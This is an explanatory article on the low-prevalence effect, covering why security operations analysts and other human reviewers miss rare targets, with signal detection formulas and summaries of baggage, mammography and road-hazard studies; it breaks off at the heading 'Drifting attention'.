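# The low-prevalence effect in security alert review: why people miss rare attacks, and seeding queues with known ones

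## Alert queues and the measures of a missed attack

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of intrusion. Monitoring software generates an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from a usual pattern, and analysts decide which alerts deserve an investigation. Nearly all alerts are harmless, so analysts spend most of their time looking for attacks they seldom find.

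In other settings, psychologists have found that people miss a target more often when it is rare than when it is common, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain the target. Rarity itself may also make SOC analysts miss attacks. If it does, some attacks will get through even though the software flagged them and the analyst who closed the alert had the skill to recognise them.

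### From alert to triage

Some monitoring programs watch network traffic, and others watch endpoints (individual laptops and servers). A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects their output and the organisation's logs, and raises its own alerts when several events fit a pattern. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked SOC staff what triggers a response from their team, and 86% named endpoint alerts, 78% automated SIEM alerts and 77% reports from users.

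*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of alert. One, for "geographic impossibility", needs action when somebody logs in to one account from two places more than 500 miles apart in less time than the journey would take. Another covers new user accounts, where the concern is an account that starts out with elevated privileges. Either event can be the work of an intruder, but the first can also be an employee using a remote connection, and the second can be a new administrator starting work.

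Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts do the triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats. Most teams are too small for much specialisation. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has two to ten people, and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock.

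In triage, wrongly closing an alert can do more harm than wrongly escalating one. An analyst who escalates a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but the colleague will probably notice the mistake. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review. An attack closed by mistake can therefore continue undisturbed.

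Analysts rely mostly on local knowledge to judge alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The interviewees described asking whether the activity was still going on and what was running on the server, then comparing the answers with what they knew of the organisation. That knowledge has gaps. One analyst's team spent time on a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team sitting next to them didn't know about it either.

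In 2013 attackers broke into the American retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card data. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's detection tool raised an alarm and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated it, but the SOC in Minneapolis took no action. The miss happened at the second review. The account doesn't show whether the rarity of real attacks contributed.

### Why nearly all alerts are harmless

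Detection rules are deliberately broad because narrow rules miss variants of an attack, but broad rules also match much ordinary business activity. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed someone whose customer sells a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The SOC could not switch the rule off because real attacks contain the same words.

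Practitioners call many of these alerts benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. They distinguish these from alerts produced by faulty rules, which have no security event behind them. Both kinds are harmless items for the analyst to close, but benign triggers are harder because the alert is technically correct and the analyst needs context to clear it.

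A third group consists of real attacks that failed. The internet is full of automated scanning and password guessing, most of which achieves nothing. Whether to count a failed attempt as a target is a choice that heavily affects the measured prevalence of attacks.

### How many alerts, and how many attacks

The best measurement comes from a single SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, a research facility with more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (USENIX Security 2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues matched 115.6 million alerts from the center's network monitoring between 2018 and 2022 against the SOC's forensic reports on successful attacks. The system produced about 134,700 alerts a day up to August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, with better-tuned rules.

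The team sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period, which lasted 578 days, by cause. Benign triggers made up 49%, including 2.7 million alerts from outside firms testing the centre's defences by arrangement. Failed attacks made up 27%, and the team could not establish a cause for another 24%. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%.

Real attacks arrive in bursts separated by months, so even that tiny figure overstates an analyst's chance of seeing one on an ordinary day. Of the 1,114 alerts, 1,101 came from one intrusion in November 2021, when an attacker entered through a misconfigured database and used the server to scan and guess passwords elsewhere until an analyst cut it off a few hours later. The other 13 came from two further attacks. Without the November intrusion, the prevalence drops to about one alert in a million, but on the day of that intrusion it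 was about 6%.

The 0.01% is a rough figure for one place. The unexplained 24% may include attacks that the SOC never found. The data leave out endpoint alerts, which matter more to many SOCs, and a research centre with an open network attracts more scanning than a company behind a firewall. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 also set off no relevant network alert, so no analyst could have caught them from that queue.

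People did not look at every alert either. An automatic system blocked 45% of the alerts in the later period, which left around 13,800 a day. If all nine staff had worked eight-hour shifts every day on nothing else, they would have had less than twenty seconds for each alert. The prevalence that matters for human error is the share of attacks among the alerts that people actually judge, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

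Analysts' own estimates are much higher than 0.01%. Half of the respondents in a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues gave figures for the alerts they process. One reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, a prevalence of 1%, and another reported 50 in every 200, or 25%. These are recollections from a handful of people, but they need not contradict the lower figure, since they describe alerts that someone chose to investigate and may include attacks that failed.

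The 99% in that study's title is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it comes from one lead analyst's remark in an interview, which the researchers took to refer mostly to benign triggers. Wei and colleagues later cited it as a rate that empirical studies report. Larger surveys also rely on impressions. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 20% of respondents put their false positives above 80%, up from 13% a year earlier, and another 42% put them between 41% and 80%. If respondents counted every harmless alert as a false positive, prevalence would be below 20% for the first group and between 20% and 59% for the second, but many probably did not count that way.

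Companies that sell products for thinning the queue publish figures as well, mostly on volume:

- The Ponemon Institute, in a study commissioned by the AI vendor Crogl, put the average at 4,330 alerts a day for seven staff, who investigate 37% of them, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026).
- Kohgadai (2025), in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, gives 960 a day from a survey by the vendor Prophet Security, and 3,181 at enterprises with over 20,000 employees. In that survey 40% of alerts went uninvestigated.
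- A paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), starts from 4,500 alerts a day and calculates that ten minutes on each would take nearly 94 full-time analysts.

The arithmetic in the last item is right (750 hours of work, in eight-hour days), but the ten minutes are an assumption. The averages differ by more than a factor of four, and none comes from logs that outsiders could check. They are good enough to show that many SOCs receive more alerts than they can read, but they don't help estimate prevalence.

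Attacks are also missed when nobody opens the alert, but the cause is then a lack of staff. Ndichu and colleagues separate these from attacks that reviewers miss by giving uninvestigated alerts their own rate. The discussion below covers only alerts that a person looked at.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Take an invented queue of 1,000 alerts in which 50 are real attacks, a prevalence of 5%. An analyst judges all of them.

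| | Analyst escalates | Analyst closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 42 hits | 8 misses | 50 |
| Harmless alerts | 152 false alarms | 798 correct closures | 950 |
| All alerts | 194 | 806 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the analyst escalates, here 42 of 50, or 84%. The miss rate is the remaining 16%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst wrongly escalates, here 152 of 950, also 16%. The miss rate is calculated only from real attacks and the false alarm rate only from harmless alerts, so neither changes merely because attacks become rarer. If the miss rate rises when prevalence falls, the analyst's behaviour has changed.

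The phrase "false positive rate" is confusing because people use it for different things. In this queue, 95% of all alerts are harmless, which is what most SOC surveys mean by the term. Of the alerts the analyst escalated, 78% are harmless. The analyst escalated 16% of the harmless alerts, and only this last figure, the false alarm rate, describes how well the analyst treats harmless alerts.

The 78% is high for an analyst who is right 84% of the time, and it rises as attacks become rarer. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the same analyst would escalate about 1,900 harmless alerts for every attack caught. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with the formal version of this point, the base-rate fallacy: where attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces far more false alarms than hits. The share of correct decisions is also a poor guide, because an analyst who closed all 1,000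 alerts unread would be right 95% of the time and miss every attack.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An analyst may have a high miss rate because they cannot tell attacks from harmless alerts, or because they can tell them apart but require a lot of evidence before escalating. Signal detection theory, the standard model for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, has a separate measure for each cause.

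The model assumes that every alert gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is an attack, pictured as a point on a line. Harmless alerts scatter around a low point and attacks around a higher one, in bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the point beyond which the reviewer says "attack", measured from the midpoint between the centres. A reviewer with a positive c needs more evidence to say "attack", and so has more misses and fewer false alarms than at c = 0.

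Two formulas follow:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (centre 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. Half of the curve lies below 0, so Φ(0) is 50%. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, the hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 16%, as in the table.

If the same analyst becomes more reluctant to flag alerts, and c moves to 1 while d′ stays at 2, the hit rate drops to Φ(0), or 50%, and the false alarm rate to Φ(−2), or about 2%. In the queue of 1,000, misses rise from 8 to 25 and false alarms fall from 152 to about 22. The share of correct decisions rises from 84% to 95%, even though the analyst now misses half the attacks and is no better or worse at telling them from harmless alerts.

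Pressures on the criterion are easy to find in real SOCs. One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts who serve outside customers are often afraid of not reporting something, so they raise many alarms to be safe, which amounts to a low c. The researchers also note that some SOCs judge staff by the number of tickets they close, which could well raise c.

Researchers calculate d′ and c from the observed hit and false alarm rates. If z is the inverse of Φ, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c is minus half the sum of the two z values. Both calculations require knowing which items were attacks, and a working SOC seldom knows that about the alerts it closed. Lemon's respondents track incidents detected (64%), time to respond (62%) and false positives (43%), and the miss rate is not among the listed metrics. The Illinois centre had unusually thorough forensic records, but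 only three successful attacks in 578 days, which is far too few to estimate anyone's hit rate. In a laboratory, the experimenter places the targets and can count every one a participant misses.

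## How much more often rare targets are missed

Psychologists who studied watchkeeping knew by the 1960s that people overlook infrequent signals. The signals in their experiments appeared only briefly, so people could miss one through a lapse of attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether people also miss rare targets when they can look for as long as they like. Their 2005 paper, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported the founding experiment on the low-prevalence effect.

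Researchers showed volunteers artificial baggage scans, in which objects overlapped as they do in an X-ray of a packed suitcase, and asked whether each scan contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Wolfe (2016) recounts in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that false alarms fell as misses rose.

The low-prevalence condition used 2,000 scans, which at 1% prevalence would contain only 20 tools. Wolfe later gave the prevalence as 2%, which would mean 40 tools. Either way, most scans yield only correct "no" answers, and halving the prevalence doubles the number of scans needed per target. This is why few laboratories have tested prevalences below 1%.

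### The rarest items

The phone game Airport Scanner, made by Kedlin, supplied data on much rarer targets. Players look for forbidden items, from water bottles to dynamite, in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of trials from the game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players missed these 73% of the time. They missed items that appeared more than 1% of the time in only 8% of cases.

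The hit rate followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, and the fitted curve accounted for about 92% of the variation. Every tenfold drop in frequency therefore lowers the hit rate by the same number of percentage points, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% lowers it as much as a drop from 10% to 1%. The curve must fail at some low frequency because a hit rate cannot fall below zero, so it can't be used to predict the hit rate for a target that appears once in a million items.

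Each frequency in the game applies to one kind of item, so a player might rarely see a particular explosive but still find other forbidden items regularly. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner instead made targets rare overall. Mitroff's explanation is that players gave low priority to items that seldom appeared. Many real searches combine both kinds of rarity. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but Mitroff and Biggs note that architectural distortion, one specific sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. The same must be true of alerts, since any one intrusion technique is rarer than attacks in general.

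Mitroff and Biggs took their data from an existing game, so part of the gap may have a cause other than rarity. The game's makers may have tended to make the hard-to-see items rare, or players may not have seen the rare items often enough to learn their shapes.

### Radiologists reading real mammograms

Players of a game lose very little by missing a bomb. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether professionals show the effect in their own work by slipping 100 test mammograms into the ordinary screening work of an urban hospital. Fifty came from women with cancer. Some of these were taken a year or two before the diagnosis. The original reader had passed them as normal, but the study's radiologist could see the tumour in hindsight. The other fifty came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

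The researchers gave the cases invented names and records and mixed them with real cases over nine months, so that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years' experience had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Each case went to one radiologist. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

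The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance. These pooled rates give a signal detection criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, and a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists apparently wanted more evidence in the clinic, and they may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue there.

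The 30% is 15 misses in 50 readings, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 19% and 44%. A bigger problem is that the two conditions differed in more than prevalence, because readers in the laboratory knew they were taking a test. Evans and colleagues answer that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That addresses effort, but readers can also say "cancer" more freely in a test, where a needless recall frightens nobody, and this could explain some of the change in criterion.

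A cleaner design was impractical. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and the researchers judged it prohibitive to have them read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. Wolfe has since suggested that low prevalence might account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening, but he assumes that prevalence explains the whole gap. He also reports similar effects in cytologists reading cervical smears and newly trained airport screeners.

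### Radiology studies that found little or no effect

Other experiments with radiologists have found a much smaller effect. In a laboratory study with data from 2003, Gur and colleagues varied prevalence and found no change in the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every criterion a reader might adopt, so the area under it measures sensitivity independently of the criterion. A reader who only became more reluctant to report cancer would miss more of it without changing the area. Evans and colleagues point out that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had moved with prevalence, which fits a change in criterion.

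Several later studies changed only how common readers expected abnormalities to be. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists judged the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the X-rays were abnormal, but the radiologists were told 9, 15 or 22, or given no number, depending on their group. Their ROC results did not change significantly.

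In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016) showed thirteen trainee radiologists ten short videos that travel through the inside of the colon, reconstructed from CT scans. The trainees watched the same videos three times, believing that the videos came from populations with a prevalence of 20%, 50% or 80%. Half of the videos contained a polyp each time. The trainees found 86% of the polyps when they expected 50% prevalence and 71% when they expected 20%, a statistically significant difference. But they found only 75% when they expected 80%, so detection did not rise steadily with expected prevalence. There were only five polyps, and two difficult ones probably produced most of the variation. The researchers concluded that expectations had no large effect.

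Expectation did affect the 33 radiologists tested by Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*. When patients' clinical histories made a lung nodule seem more likely, the radiologists reported too many nodules, which is the opposite error to missing more targets when they seem unlikely.

These results conflict less with the mammography study than they seem to. The prevalence readers were told to expect never fell below 20% in the colon study or 30% in the chest study, which is not rare. In both studies, it also differed from the proportion of abnormal cases they then saw. Being told that disease is uncommon may affect readers less than seeing hundreds of normal images in a row. The colon study also gave readers no feedback on their answers, which matters a good deal.

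### Road hazards and the role of feedback

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, directly tested the effect of feedback. They recruited licensed drivers online and showed them dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. The drivers had to say whether each clip contained a hazard that needed an immediate response, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly.

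In the first experiment, 16 drivers learned after every clip whether they had been right. They missed 18.2% of the hazards at 50% prevalence and 39.7% at 4%, while their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, but d′ did not change significantly, so they could recognise hazards about equally well in both conditions but were much less willing to report one when hazards were rare. The effect therefore also occurs in moving scenes that people see only briefly. It persisted in another group who could correct hasty key presses, and who missed 34.1% of hazards at low prevalence and 18.0% at high prevalence.

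The effect almost vanished without feedback on each clip. Sixteen new drivers, who saw only their overall score every 60 clips, missed 26.6% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 23.6% at 50%, a difference well within chance. Another group, told only about the hazards they had missed, missed 25.6% and 16.1%. Kosovicheva and colleagues link this to earlier work in which people learned from feedback how rare the targets were and became more cautious about reporting them. In some experiments without feedback, people instead broadened what they counted as a target.

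Security analysts get feedback mostly on their false alarms, since a wrongly closed alert may not be reviewed again. None of the road experiments gave feedback on false alarms alone, which would be the closest match to the analysts' situation. The researchers suspect that drivers who keep noticing they braked needlessly become less ready to brake, and analysts whose escalations keep turning out to be harmless could plausibly become less ready to escalate.

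The fifth experiment used a lower prevalence, with 32 drivers and full feedback. They missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. Each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so one miss changed a driver's miss rate by 20 points, and the average is more reliable than any individual's score. Half of the drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events, with an instruction to look out for them, but it made no significant difference.

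### How much people differ

Individuals vary widely around the average. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students at Michigan State University. Each student searched displays of 24 symbols for a letter T among L shapes drawn to be easily confused with it. One condition had 27 targets in 54 displays (50% prevalence), and the other had 27 targets in 270 displays (10%).

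When targets were rare, the hit rate fell from 58% to 40%, and the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.4%. The search was hard enough that students missed 42% of the targets even when these were common. The rise to 60% is therefore modest as a ratio, but the 18-point increase is close to the 23-point increase in the founding experiment, where the starting miss rate was only 7%. Whether rarity doubles or quadruples misses depends heavily on how easy the targets were to begin with.

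The published standard error implies that students' scores at 10% prevalence had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If every student had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 9 points across 27 targets, so most of the spread reflects real differences between students. Peltier and Becker also cite an earlier experiment in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

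The best predictor of a student's performance at 10% prevalence was their score at 50%, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Adding visual working memory, sustained attention, control of attention and introversion brought the total to 52%. Employers could therefore learn something about how a candidate would perform on rare targets from a short test with common ones, which takes far less time than thousands of mostly empty trials. It is unclear whether this holds for professionals, since the participants were students and training might even out some of the differences.

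### The prevalence of attacks in real queues

Experiments have tested prevalences in the upper part of the range that SOCs report, but hardly any in the lower part. The table compares the lowest prevalence in each main study with the figures for real alerts.

| What people looked at | Source | Prevalence | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter displays, students | Peltier and Becker | 10% | 60% |
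| Road clips, drivers with feedback | Kosovicheva and colleagues | 1% | 57% |
| Artificial baggage, volunteers | Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 1% | 30% |
| Mammograms, radiologists in the clinic | Evans and colleagues | about 1% | 30% |
| Rarest items in a phone game | Mitroff and Biggs | under 0.15% per item | 73% |
| Alerts, by two analysts' estimates | Alahmadi and colleagues | 1% and 25% | not measured |
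| Network alerts at the Illinois centre | Yang and colleagues | 0.01% | not measured |
| The same alerts without the largest intrusion | Yang and colleagues | about 0.0001% | not measured |

The miss rates come from tasks of very different difficulty, so they do not form a single curve. If the analysts' estimates are right, the laboratory results cover the relevant prevalence, and the main uncertainty is whether reading alerts resembles searching pictures. If people had to judge the raw Illinois stream, prevalence would be a hundred times lower than in any of the controlled experiments, and only the game gives a hint of how miss rates change below the prevalences those experiments tested.

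Laboratories are unlikely to close that gap just by having participants judge more alerts. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a participant would have to judge 200,000 alerts to see 20 attacks, which would take about 69 eight-hour days at ten seconds per alert.

The experiments also held prevalence steady within each condition, while the attacks at Illinois came in bursts. An analyst would have seen the first alert of a burst after months in which almost no alerts were real attacks.

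## Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have proposed that the low-prevalence effect may arise because people demand too much evidence, stop looking too soon, press the wrong key, look at the target without recognising it, or think about something else. Most of their experiments used students or paid volunteers who searched for letters on a screen, so the results are better evidence of how the effect arises than of how large it is in any workplace.

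### A stricter criterion

For the analyst with d′ = 2, raising c from 0 to 0.8 lowers the hit rate from 84% to Φ(1 − 0.8), or 58%, so the miss rate rises from 16% to 42%. The false alarm rate falls from 16% to Φ(−1 − 0.8), or 3.6%.

Rarity gives people a sound reason to raise c. At a point x on the evidence line, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, an attack is e^(d′x) times as likely as a harmless alert to have produced that evidence. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should say "attack" only where this factor is larger than the odds against an attack, which at prevalence p are (1 − p)/p. The criterion that minimises mistakes is therefore

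c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

At a prevalence of 50%, the formula gives a criterion of 0. At 1%, with d′ = 2, it gives 2.3, and an analyst who used that criterion would miss 90% of attacks. In 10,000 alerts with 100 attacks, the analyst would miss 90 attacks and raise about 5 false alarms. At c = 0, the same analyst would miss 16 attacks but raise about 1,570 false alarms, so the stricter criterion reduces total mistakes from nearly 1,600 to 95.

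The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed attack is k times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio needed to report a target falls to (1 − p)/(kp), and with k = 99 the best criterion at 1% prevalence is 0 again. A security team therefore has a much stronger reason to keep c low than a volunteer who loses nothing by missing a letter T.

People in experiments do move c in this direction, but by less than the formula gives. For the students Peltier and Becker tested, the pooled hit and false alarm rates imply a c of 0.93 at 50% prevalence and 1.45 at 10%, with d′ at about 2.3 and 2.4 respectively. That is a rise in c of about 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 under the formula.

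Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern when they pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1% to 30% and one of 40% to 60%. They measured differences in standard deviations, not in units of c. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which could be chance. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger for every additional 20 percentage points between the two prevalences.

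The direction of the shift is well supported, but the average of 1.80 is probably too high. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which often happens when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies explain this pattern better, and they note that unpublished null results would be unlikely to overturn the finding. They could use fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons because the other publications left out the necessary data. Most of the low prevalences were between 2% and 5%, so the average is weak evidence about rarer targets.

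A measured rise in c doesn't show how people reached their answers. Searchers will say "no" more often if they judge each item more strictly or if they look at fewer items.

### Giving up sooner

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that rarity does both. Their model builds on an older account of how people search a crowded image:

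1. A quick first impression of the whole image picks out items that stand out or resemble the target.
2. The searcher attends to one of these items and gathers evidence about it.
3. If the evidence exceeds the decision criterion, the searcher answers "yes" and the search ends. Otherwise the searcher rejects the item and goes on to another.
4. When the search has gone on long enough to reach the quitting threshold, the searcher answers "no".

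When targets become rare, the criterion in step 3 rises and the quitting threshold in step 4 falls. Both changes cause misses, and their effects on the hit rate multiply. Suppose a searcher usually inspects 16 of the 20 items in an image and recognises the target 90% of the time when they reach it. The hit rate is 80% of 90%, or 72%. If rarity makes the searcher stop after 12 items and recognise the target only 80% of the time, the hit rate falls to 60% of 80%, or 48%. The searcher now misses 52% of targets. They never reach 40% of targets, and they look at another 12% but reject them.

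To test the model, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually lowered prevalence from 100% to 0 over 500 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to answer "no" changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity and the time they took to answer "yes" did not. If rarity had affected only a final verdict on the whole image, people would have had no reason to spend less time on images without a target.

People seem to set their quitting threshold partly by how long they usually take to find a target. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports experiments that tracked participants' eyes and secretly added a target to the display at a chosen moment, near where the person was looking. Participants who usually found targets within about two seconds inspected fewer items on displays without a target than those who needed about four. In one experiment, they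 gave up more than three seconds (25%) sooner than people who searched ordinary displays. An analyst who mostly catches obvious attacks might similarly learn that a short look is enough, though these experiments did not involve security alerts.

Early quitting cannot explain the whole effect, because people also miss rare targets when they have no way to quit. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had volunteers watch 24 letter shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and press a key whenever they saw a target. The volunteers had no separate images to finish and no key for reporting that a target was absent. Another group searched still displays that stayed up for six seconds whatever they pressed. Averaged over both kinds of display, the 193 participants found 48.4% of targets at 40% prevalence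 and 43.5% at 10%. The gap was about the same for moving and still displays.

In a second experiment, half of the displays held a target, but one target letter appeared on 40% of displays and another on 10%. Targets were common overall, so people had no reason to quit early, yet they found 36.8% of the rare letters compared with 41.4% of the common ones. Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises the threshold in step 1, so people look closely at fewer items.

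These gaps are only about five points, much smaller than in the experiments described earlier, and 193 people in four groups were too few to tell whether the effect was, say, half as large for moving displays. The results do show that the effect persists when people have no chance to quit, which fits the older studies of watchkeeping, in which the display changed at its own pace.

As with the still displays, an analyst reviewing an alert decides when to stop searching. An analyst who closes an alert after reading its title has quit early in the model's sense. But the rest of the evidence is often in other systems, so continuing the search takes more effort than moving the eyes.

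### Hasty "no" answers

In a long run of images with no target, people press the "no" key hundreds of times. They may then press it out of habit and notice a target a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* by letting people take back an answer.

Twenty young adults looked for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each completed 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Only ten of them could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer.

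| Prevalence | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two columns on the right describe the ten people who had the correction key. They initially missed about as many targets as the others, then corrected most of those misses, and 94% of their corrections turned a miss into a hit. After corrections, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. In the group without the key, people had been answering 231 milliseconds faster before a missed target than before one they found. They slowed down after a miss even though nobody had told them they were wrong, so apparently they often knew.

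Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence mostly causes errors of action, and that people had seen the targets they missed. That was a strong conclusion to draw from ten people in each group. The miss rate after corrections was still 10% for rare targets and 4% for common ones, and a test on so few people could easily fail to detect a gap of that size.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a harder search, through X-ray images of baggage, in which people could also correct their answers. They reported the result in their title, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, summarizes the later work as finding that corrections had only a marginal effect when the task was difficult. The road-hazard drivers who could correct their answers also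 still missed more of the rare hazards.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. People looking for a hammer among toys usually see it, so most of the remaining errors come from pressing the wrong key. In a cluttered X-ray, people often don't notice the weapon at all, so a correction key can't help. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that pressing the wrong key explains misses by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, because their own participants answered in under three seconds on average.

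Slips should therefore matter most where analysts close alerts in seconds or in batches. Analysts can normally reopen a closed alert easily, much like using the correction key, but they have to notice the mistake before the alert disappears from view.

### Targets never seen and targets not recognised

Eye trackers can separate these failures because they record where a person looked. Researchers usually sort misses by a scheme that Kundel and colleagues developed in radiology. In a search error, the person never looked at the target. In a recognition error, they looked at it briefly but didn't report it. In a decision error, they looked at it for a long time and still rejected it. The boundaries are rough. *Errors in visual search* (2025) points out that a glance landing near a high-contrast letter may be enough to identify it, while the same glance would not be enough to identify a faint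 one.

Peltier and Becker (2016) reasoned that a lower quitting threshold should leave more targets unseen, and that a stricter criterion should make people reject more targets they have looked at. In their eye-tracking experiment, 76% of misses at 10% prevalence were targets that people never looked at.

A newer experiment found a more even split between targets people never looked at and targets they looked at but didn't report. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched 24 letter shapes for either a T or an O, each present on 10% of displays. In ordinary searches, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 18% of all targets, a little over half of those they missed, and looked at about 14% without reporting them. On displays with no target, they looked at an average of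 16.5 of the 24 items over about seven seconds before answering "no", leaving nearly a third unexamined.

Other eye-tracking studies attribute misses more to failures to recognise the target. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, showed 16 people displays in pairs. One display in each pair held a target 95% of the time and the other 5%, always in the same order, so people learned when to expect one. Prevalence did not affect how soon they looked at the target, but after looking at it, they were less likely to recognise it where they did not expect one.

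The experiment also separated the effect of expecting few targets from the effect of lacking recent practice at recognising them. In one condition, the target had the same colour in both displays, so frequent targets in one display kept the searcher familiar with the rare ones in the other. In the other condition, the rare target had its own colour. People failed to recognise rare targets in both conditions, but the effect was about twice as large when the colours differed. Low expectation was enough to make people overlook targets they had looked at, and not having seen an example recently made it worse. These estimates are based on few events, because the 320 pairs contained only 16 rare targets.

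The disagreement about which error dominates may come from how the experiments made targets rare. Peltier and Becker made targets rare overall, which gives people a reason to stop searching early. Godwin's team, whose earlier work also pointed to recognition errors, used two targets, one more common than the other, so a target was often present and stopping early was a poor strategy. Attacks are rare overall, and some kinds are rarer than others, so both kinds of error seem likely.

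Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, also ran some experiments in which viewers could not end a display early because items appeared one after another in rapid succession. People still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

An analyst makes the equivalent of a search error by closing an alert without opening the log that would have exposed the attack. A recognition error would be reading that log and mistaking the attacker's commands for an administrator's. A checklist that requires the analyst to open the log could prevent the first error but not the second.

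### Drifting attention

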